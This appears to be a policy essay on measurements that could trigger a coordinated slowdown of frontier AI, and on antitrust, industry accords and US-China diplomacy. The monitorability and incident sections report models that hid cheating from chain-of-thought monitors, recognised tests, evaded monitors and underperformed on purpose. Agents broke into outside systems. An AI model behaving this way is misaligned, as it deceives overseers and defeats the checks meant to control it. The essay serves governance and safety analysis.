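Most of the stops of 2026 followed an accident or an executive's private judgement, so rivals could not have predicted them. A shared measurement could make slowing more predictable. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tracked the same measurement and promised to slow down when it reached a certain value, each would know when the others were due to act. That might be enough to get them to slow down if they are in an assurance game, where each company would slow if it trusted the others to do so.

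A measurement meant to set off a slowdown has to do so while there is still time to act. Companies must not be able to lower it without also lowering the danger, and rivals must be able to see it. Before anyone gets close to the threshold, everyone also has to agree on it and on the consequences of crossing it, because a company facing an expensive stop will find reasons to interpret the evidence in its own favour. No candidate measurement does well on all four requirements. Early signs are usually indirect, and the most direct evidence of danger is held by companies that have reasons to keep it private.

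### Training compute

The simplest candidate is the amount of computation used to train a model. The usual threshold is 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. It would take 30,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, a little over three months to reach it. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report training runs above this threshold. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same number in its frontier AI law later that year.

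A company knows in advance roughly how much computation a training run will take, so a compute trigger can take effect before the run begins. Its weakness is that capability also depends on other things. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A rule that applied only above that threshold would have missed them. Outside estimates of the computation used had typically been too high.

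The disclosure also worries people who want international limits on training. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. backslashN adds that many proposed agreements assume inspectors can watch every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. If frontier models need less computation than people thought, inspectors would need to watch smaller clusters too. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed 10²⁶ operations, since Anthropic spoke only of "most" models.

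Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would have to do so repeatedly. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. A threshold lowered to match would then cover many developers far behind the frontier, which would have advanced in the meantime.

### What models can do

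Capability tests measure the danger more directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for biological weapons risk in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without. The developer measures how much the model raises their success rate.

The best-known measure of progress towards recursive self-improvement is the length of task a model can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to an Anthropic text reprinted by the Chinese site 53AI, Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, which METR called the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. On another test, which measures whether models can reproduce research results, they went from a success rate of about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect scores fifteen months later.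 In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Longer tests take a lot of human time. To test whether a model could do a month's work, or 160 hours, an evaluator might need 50 tasks of that length, with three people timed on each. That would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of one person's working time, and a new generation of models might arrive before the evaluator had finished. Models have already passed a trigger set at a day's work, but nobody could yet confirm that a model had reached one set at a month's work.

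Anthropic's threshold (a doubling of progress) and OpenAI's (a fivefold acceleration) are also hard to apply because nobody has a proper unit of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. If a model's score on a test goes from 60% to 80% to 90%, the gains are shrinking, but its errors halve each time, from 40% to 20% to 10%, which looks like steady progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) partly gets around this by comparing four measures and checking which curves best predict data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, but that would not settle whether progress had doubled.

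The result also depends on which models count. Anthropic's capability index rose by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. According to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, Opus 4.7 scored about one point above that trend, or less than a month ahead of it. A trigger based only on models on general sale would not have been set off, although Anthropic had already built the stronger Mythos. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported from Kaplan's charts that by December the company had three more unreleased models, from August, September and November. In those charts, the November model scored well above Anthropic's best public one, which rivals learned because Anthropic chose to publish the information.

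### The share of research that AI does

A more direct measure of recursive self-improvement is the share of AI research that AI performs. The best-known figure is Favaro and Clark's from June, that AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, though writing code is only part of research. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) expected AI systems to be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, but gave no percentage.

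The exact share of research work done by AI matters most when it is high. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research could go at most five times as fast. At 90% the limit is ten times, and at 95% it is twenty. A company that could measure the share only to within five percentage points could not tell a possible tenfold acceleration from a twentyfold one. Real gains would be smaller than these limits because experiments need chips and time.

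Public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up research inside a company, as Anthropic points out. Most of the evidence that could show this is private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on a model released that month, endorsed the release but judged that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and could not be relied on for the next major model.

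Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a partial remedy. The company published a snapshot of how much of its research is done by AI, how well it can oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power, and it plans to let embedded evaluators track such numbers. If other companies did the same, using the same definitions, rivals could at least compare trends.

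### Perplexity

In November OpenAI proposed a measurement that any company can calculate. A language model predicts text one *token* at a time, and a token is often a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how poorly, on average, the model predicts the token that actually comes next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the *log-perplexity*, also called the loss, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. A lower loss is better.

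Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.80. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. A better model that gives the middle token 0.31 instead of 0.25 scores 0.70.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the perplexity scores of the company's models. He expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they would be. At 0.69, a model is about as uncertain on average as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity and other measurements to set shared safety standards, with limits that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

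*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Models would take eleven months to pass through Pachocki's window at the earlier rate, but about seven weeks at the recent one. That would leave very little time to negotiate a limit if nobody had agreed one beforehand.

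Developers measure perplexity on the raw model, before the later training that turns it into an agent. This is an advantage over capability tests, because a raw model is probably less able to recognise a test and underperform on purpose. But perplexity leaves out everything that later training adds, as Kaplan noted in reply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being released almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored better than either. A limit set between those scores would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2, which is more capable.

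Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. If two equally good models have a total surprise of 100 on the same document, and the first splits it into 130 tokens and the second into 150, their log-perplexities are 0.77 and 0.67. The first appears to be above Pachocki's window and the second already below it. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for it was not hard.

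Cheating is a more serious worry. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a company could easily worsen a model's perplexity while hardly affecting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that sabotaging a model's score on a known set of texts would be trivial. An auditor could make such sabotage harder by choosing the texts after the company finishes training.

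A limit also needs a value. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman repeated the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say what the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is accurate about what OpenAI has promised so far, though a little harsh, since Pachocki at least named the range that concerned him and OpenAI gave its rivals useful information by publishing its scores. Choosing a value would be hard in any case. As Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked about the published chart, nobody had predicted which abilities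 would appear at which score.

### Whether people can still monitor a model

Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. A second model usually reads this and flags anything suspicious. Pachocki expects this method to degrade further, and says the milestone that would let companies cross the first limit could be, for example, developing a new method to replace it.

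A monitorability trigger has a great advantage over the other measures because it also sets the condition for resuming. A company that slows because it can no longer follow what its models are doing knows what it has to fix. An evaluator could measure monitorability by having a model attempt forbidden actions in a controlled setting and recording the share that the monitor catches. If the companies agreed on a minimum of 95%, a result of 90% would stop work until the monitor reached 95%.

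But a company can also make the measure unreliable by training its models to score well on it. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought. The model often kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to do so. A company that trained its models to produce innocent-looking reasoning would make them appear safer and lose its ability to see the danger.

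Models are also getting better at recognising tests. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. People did better, at 92%. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra described more signs than before that the model recognised when it was being tested. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Pachocki expects models' awareness of being tested to increase further.

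When models can detect that they are being tested, the resulting errors mostly favour continuing development. A model that hides an ability sets off a capability trigger late or not at all, and a model that behaves well only in tests makes it look safe to resume. Evaluators can make tests more realistic or look inside the network for signs that the model has detected a test, but a test that finds no problem is weaker evidence than it was when models could not distinguish tests from real use.

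### False alarms and missed alarms

Any trigger will sometimes stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through, and changing its threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. Suppose, for illustration, that companies test 100 new models, of which 10 are dangerous.

| Test | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models stopped | Alarms that are right |
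|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9 | 1 | 18 | 9 of 27 |
| Strict | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 of 9 |
| Sensitive, but a third of the models it would have caught hide their abilities | 6 | 4 | 18 | 6 of 24 |

Even with the sensitive test, two alarms in three are false, because harmless models are far more common than dangerous ones. A company that had stopped for several false alarms would be tempted to switch to the strict test, which avoids 15 false alarms but misses three more dangerous models. The switch makes sense only if missing a dangerous model does less than five times the harm of a false alarm. That seems very unlikely if the missed model could cause a catastrophe, but the company bears all the harm of a false alarm and would share the harm of a missed model with everybody else. If models hide their abilities, the sensitive test misses as many dangerous models as the strict one and still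 stops 18 harmless ones.

Rivals who test separately may also get different results. Suppose two companies both reach a dangerous level, and each has its own test with a 90% chance of detecting it. If the tests' errors are independent, both alarms go off only 81% of the time, or 36% with the strict test. The rest of the time, at least one company sees no reason to stop. A shared test would give both companies the same answer, but it would miss the danger for both 10% of the time, whereas two separate sensitive tests would both miss it only 1% of the time. The companies could keep separate tests and agree that either alarm stops both, if they were willing to accept more false alarms.

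### A safety case or a cap on research

A *safety case* is a documented argument that a system's risk is acceptable. If a rule relied on safety cases, a developer whose model reached a certain capability would have to make one before going further. Amodei favours tying safeguards to capability, and wants governments to be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. If he is right, a rule should require careful training, the ability to look inside the model and a willingness to hold it back, and a developer that can show these should not have to wait.

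The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies use for capability research, regardless of what their models can do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their chips and that an independent auditor verify it. Companies would then shift computing power from capability research to customers and safety work. In the paper's illustration, capability research falls from roughly 65% of computing power to 20%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay by about a year the intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration they expect from recursive self-improvement. The group expects a 60 to 90 day waiting period to delay it by only about two months.

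They object to safety cases mainly because nobody yet knows how to judge one. Lifland thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given the present state of risk assessment, but he still supports giving governments the power to block models. Stein-Perlman adds that companies would keep discovering better methods while a limit on models was in force. They could apply those methods as soon as the limit ended, and if a rival stole them, the slowdown might end. A cap on research slows the discovery of those methods.

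Kaplan's disclosure supports the cap, because the cap applies to the experiments needed to find better training methods, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The disclosure does weaken any rule about the size of a single training run, since better methods have made large runs less necessary.

Someone still has to decide what counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that would slow progress, that companies could not evade by relabelling their work, and that experts could apply without much disagreement. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three criteria, but it would also restrict safety research and customer service. They therefore exempt some kinds of work, but would rather count harmless work as capability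 research than miss useful capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a fuller version of the proposal, would have companies log each job with its chips, user, model and data. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

The better argument for safety cases is political. A cap restricts a company from the first day, whether or not its models are dangerous, so it appeals mainly to people who already think the danger is close. A capability trigger, like other if-then commitments, can also appeal to sceptics. But a cap can start on a fixed date, as Eisenhower's test halt did, without anyone having to agree that a model has become dangerous. A compromise would be to have a shared measurement start the cap automatically and use safety cases to decide when to loosen it. Sceptics could then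 sign, and companies would already have slowed before anyone had to make the hardest judgement.

### Incidents

The most persuasive trigger so far has been an accident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, both leading companies paused some of their training. It was obvious without a benchmark that something had gone wrong. All sides learn of a public incident at nearly the same time, and no company can dismiss it as an artefact of the test.

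But a rule that triggers a slowdown after harm has occurred works only if small accidents come before large ones, and a capable model that understood the rule would have reason to avoid the small ones. The rule also has to specify in advance how severe an incident must be to count. For example, it could count any unauthorised access by a model to an outside computer system.

An incident trigger can also reward companies for not looking. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs to find its three incidents. If a company with the same record had reviewed 10,000 runs at random, it would have had about a one-in-five chance of finding at least one of the three. If it found none, it would have looked safer than Anthropic only because it searched less. A fair rule would have to require every company to search equally thoroughly, and punish concealing an incident more severely than having one.

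### Lines that have already been crossed

Some critics of the AI companies propose "retroactive" if-then commitments. They ask what conditions a sensible person in 2020 would have set for stopping AI development. One likely condition is that an AI model deceives people or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done both in experiments, or come close, without a general halt. The critics conclude that companies should act as though they had made those commitments, and pause until safety researchers agree on which safeguards are necessary and developers have put them in place.

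One reply is that people know more now than in 2020, when they had to guess what a dangerous model would look like. Models turned out to deceive people in tests well before they could do great damage, though many would then have assumed that a model able to deceive its developers could also escape their control. The Asilomar rules were also meant to be loosened with experience, and loosening them did no documented harm.

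The reply is right that an old line can be in the wrong place, but the same argument would justify crossing any line. For more than a decade, DuPont kept asking for better evidence, and each request looked reasonable at the time. The critics also do not have to show that today's models will certainly cause a catastrophe, because a precautionary line is meant for models that might. The weakest part of the critics' proposal is how the pause would end. Lifland and Amodei disagree about whether alignment needs many more years of work, so waiting for researchers to agree could halt development indefinitely, which few companies would accept.

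Whether a company changes its trigger for a slowdown because of new knowledge or convenience depends largely on when it makes the change and who approves it. Anthropic judged its own reasons when it loosened its policy in 2024 and again in 2026. Such changes would be more believable if companies could tighten a trigger at any time but loosen it only with an outside body's consent, and only for models they had not yet begun to train.

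## How rival companies could slow together

Rival companies that want a shared trigger for slowing down have to agree on what it is and what each of them will do when it is met. In July 2026, their employees asked the American government for help with this. Within two months, the heads of the leading companies had publicly agreed that progress should be slower, and some of their customers had sued them over it.

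### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its only request is for Washington to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted only the option to pause later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

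On the first day 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously. The signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 in all. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but xAI was conspicuously missing, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios, so the statement was not simply a protest by staff against their employers.

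The signatories disagree about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, would prefer the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the text plays down the danger. He wrote that the authorities would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. A blunter text would probably have attracted far fewer signatures. Because the request is so modest, a signature is weak evidence that the person, let alone the company, would accept an actual slowdown.

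Altman went further in September, telling OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its most advanced work and that he hoped rivals would follow (Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*). He added that some might refuse (华尔街见闻's *Sam Altman告知员工：OpenAI对放慢顶尖AI的研发速度持开放态度*). On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Altman publicly backed pacing and said that it would be worth the downsides (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)). He has also taken employees through three proposals discussed in the industry (The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*). These remarks are what one would expect from a company in an assurance game, but OpenAI would need some arrangement with its competitors to act on them.

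### Why an agreement to slow may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal *per se*, meaning courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually among these, because competitors who jointly produce less can charge more. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause looks like such an agreement, since the companies promise one another to stop developing and releasing products.

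Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law if rival companies agree to slow down together. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering endangers the public. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards an AI pause, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers would have to expect years of litigation before the courts settled the question.

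The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone found a remedy. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal contract to stop carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another's work. As Felstead observes, the features that would make companies keep to a pause, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, also help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

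The US Supreme Court has said that matching a rival's prices without an agreement is "not in itself unlawful", and the same reasoning should let an AI company see a rival pause and follow. Publicly offering "We will slow down if they do" is riskier, because it closely resembles an offer that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has challenged. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with analysts to propose ending a price war with its only competitor.

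Four paying subscribers make this argument in a lawsuit filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the owner of Grok. They allege that the companies reached an illegal agreement when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's essay (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Their weakest evidence is the employees' statement, which they cite as an early stage of the conspiracy, because American law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government. Their claim about September also has a gap, because several executives can say that progress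 should be slower without each promising to slow down.

Even a weak case can deter a company, because the law triples antitrust damages. Suppose a court found that a joint six-week pause had made Anthropic's products worth 5% less. On six weeks' sales of $7.5 billion, the damages would be $375 million, or about $1.1 billion after tripling. That is more than the $750 million the company would lose if the pause cut those sales by a tenth. Only a joint pause carries this legal risk, so antitrust law makes companies less willing to slow together without making it easier to slow alone.

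Courts and regulators have good reason to distrust agreements between rivals to slow development. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. If the allegation was true, their joint slowdown made the public less safe.

### What official permission would change

| Form of permission | Effect | Remaining legal risk |
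|---|---|---|
| Guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC | Explain how the agencies would judge a joint pause | Private and state lawsuits |
| A Justice Department review letter | States whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan | The same, and the department can change its mind |
| An exemption passed by Congress | Allows the agreements it covers | Disputes about what it covers |
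| A law requiring companies to stop | Replaces the agreement with a legal duty | Very little |

Informal government approval would not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by saying that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved it.

Amodei asked the government in September to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and the administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin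 Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). State attorneys general, who can bring their own cases, oppose exceptions for particular industries, according to the law firm Wiley (*State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Nearly all of them opposed an exemption passed by Congress, but many supported narrower permission through guidance or prompt review letters. One warned against letting antitrust agencies weigh safety against competition at all, because they would soon be weighing other social goals too. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

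The agencies have been considering new guidelines since February, when they asked for public comments. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, told them that collaboration in AI can help competition. The International Center for Law & Economics cited a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only models already on sale. Unreleased models matter most for a slowdown, and the International Center suggested that antitrust worries may keep companies from sharing them.

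A review letter for one carefully limited plan looks like the most realistic remedy. It would let companies discuss shared tests and an auditor with less fear of government action, though it would not have prevented September's lawsuit.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

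- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

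None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or requires it to stop after a bad audit. The accord creates no legal duties, although it says that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

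The accord's outside audits could still give companies some assurance about their rivals, including the evidence of rivals' safety that Anthropic's policy requires before the company has to match them. But the auditors report to the audited company's own board, so rivals would see the results only if the company published them. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, though the accord does not require them to agree on how safe a model must be before work continues. Such an agreement would slow any company that fell short, and it would probably be easier to defend in court than an agreement on speed.

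### A federal law

Amodei has proposed legislation that would let the federal government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, which attacks the idea. The law would bind every company, willing or not, so a company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals would not need to trust them. Legislation is also, according to Felstead, the cleanest answer to the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

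The decision would then depend on Congress's threshold for slowing AI development rather than the companies'. In August, Congressman Josh Gottheimer called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026), but Trump has resisted new safety rules. Even a sympathetic Congress might be slow to act. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow. A testing law would also slow development only when models failed the tests or had to wait.

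### The state legislators' call

Five state lawmakers who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked for something much closer to a joint slowdown. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The lawmakers want the companies to negotiate the framework jointly, outsiders to be able to verify it, and cooperation to last until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken progress on capability. They say the framework should not replace government action, which they expect to be too slow.

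Of the proposals addressed to companies, this one would do the most to lower the slowdown threshold by assurance, because each company would know what its rivals had promised and whether they were keeping to it. For the same reason, it is also the most exposed to antitrust law. The legislators' request does not protect the companies from that law. A state can shield competitors from federal antitrust law only if it clearly adopts a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises the result, and a letter does neither. The legislators also leave the companies to decide how much to slow and what would count as safety overtaking capability.

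### A pledge by researchers

Researchers themselves could also try to slow their companies through a conditional pledge. Each signatory would promise to stop capability work for a fixed number of months, but only if enough colleagues at every leading company sign too. During those months, they could take leave or do only safety research.

Suppose three companies each employ 1,000 capability researchers, and a pledge to stop work takes effect once 400 (40%) have signed at each company. So far 480, 430 and 395 have signed. All 1,305 signatories keep working because the third company is five short. When five more people sign there, 1,310 researchers stop on an agreed date, and each knows that at least 400 people at every rival have promised to do the same. Signing early carries little risk, which helps because nobody wants to go first. The pledge gives researchers some assurance about their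 rivals, but their employers would face a slowdown they had not chosen.

However, if 31 people at the second company withdrew just before the date, its count would fall to 399 and nobody would have to stop. A lower threshold would be easier to reach but would slow the work less. The response to *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that 40% is a long way off. Signing it committed nobody to anything, and Mowshowitz quotes estimates that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Researchers were probably more willing to sign than other staff, but they would also risk their jobs. Foreign employees on H-1B visas generally have 60 days to find another sponsor if they are dismissed.

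Organisers would have to confirm that signatories work at these companies without exposing them to their managers. Companies a few months behind the leaders could catch up if their own researchers did not join. The people who walked out would tend to be those most worried about safety, leaving capability work to colleagues who worry less. The pledge would also become less effective as AI takes over more of the research, so it would work best well before the danger is greatest.

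### Regulatory capture and self-policing

Ferguson's objection is stronger than the usual complaint about lobbying because it concerns requests for both regulation, whose cost could keep new competitors out, and an antitrust exemption, which would let the existing companies stop competing with one another. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The Washington Examiner compares Amodei's plan to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. Sacks adds that models would have to wait for testing while China accepted no such delay.

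Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the statement, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that the signatories he knows are sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because the alternative is frightening. He is probably right about his colleagues, but sincere people can still support a rule that enriches their employer. Kahn answers Sacks that San Francisco's restaurants face plenty of regulation and the city still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is weak, because a kitchen inspection costs little and frontier AI has only a handful of competitors to lose. A better safeguard would limit both the rules and any exemption to the largest developers, and forbid them to discuss prices or customers.

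Other critics think the companies are asking for too little. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Joe Biden, dismissed the White House accord and said that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" (ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026)). The AI Daily Brief relays the complaint that the industry is asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The companies can fairly answer that they would lose their lead if they stopped alone and that stopping together might be illegal. But antitrust law does not prevent any of them from adopting a longer waiting period or publishing its audits.

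On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Under the accord, independent directors are supposed to catch such failures, but they can do so only if the warnings reach them and they are willing to overrule the chief executive.

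## What the United States and China would need to agree

An American law or accord would not slow Chinese companies. The United States can slow alone for about as long as China needs to catch up, probably six to twelve months. A longer slowdown would require China to slow too. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI at each meeting. Neither has publicly offered to slow AI development or said what would persuade him to.

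### The American position

At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity (ChinaTechNews, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026), and has said that what mainly matters in the AI race is beating China (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A leader who sees little danger and a large prize falls in the lowest risk range of the two-country game, where a country advances whatever its rival does. If Trump's remarks reflect what he believes, proof that China had stopped would not be enough to make him stop.

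Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the diplomacy, sees a danger in Chinese models. He said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On this view, slowing down makes the country less safe. Bessent also thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own AI chips. If he is right, the United States can be more cautious than estimates of a few months' lead suggest, though he did not draw that conclusion.

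The administration has been more flexible in private than in public. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had just held talks on AI while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Four days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, Trump signed the White House accord with six American companies.

An accord among American AI companies could reasonably come before a treaty with China. The companies could sign it without China's consent, whereas the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons took nine years to negotiate. American auditors would also gain experience before Washington asked Beijing to accept similar audits. But the accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so China would have no American limit to match.

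Congress has competing aims. Some members, such as Josh Gottheimer, want mandatory safety rules. The Washington Sun reported in early December that lawmakers were also considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill. Supporters of the controls mostly want to slow China.

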